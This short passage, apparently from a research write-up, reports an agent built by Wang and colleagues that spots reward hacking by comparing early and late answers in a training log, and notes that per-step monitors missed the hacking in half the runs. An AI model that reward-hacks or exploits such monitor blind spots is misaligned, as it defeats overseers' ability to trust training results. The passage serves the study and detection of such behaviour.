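Comparing early answers with late ones also helps, since a late answer may look good on its own. Wang and colleagues built an agent that makes this comparison using only the training log. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the runs.
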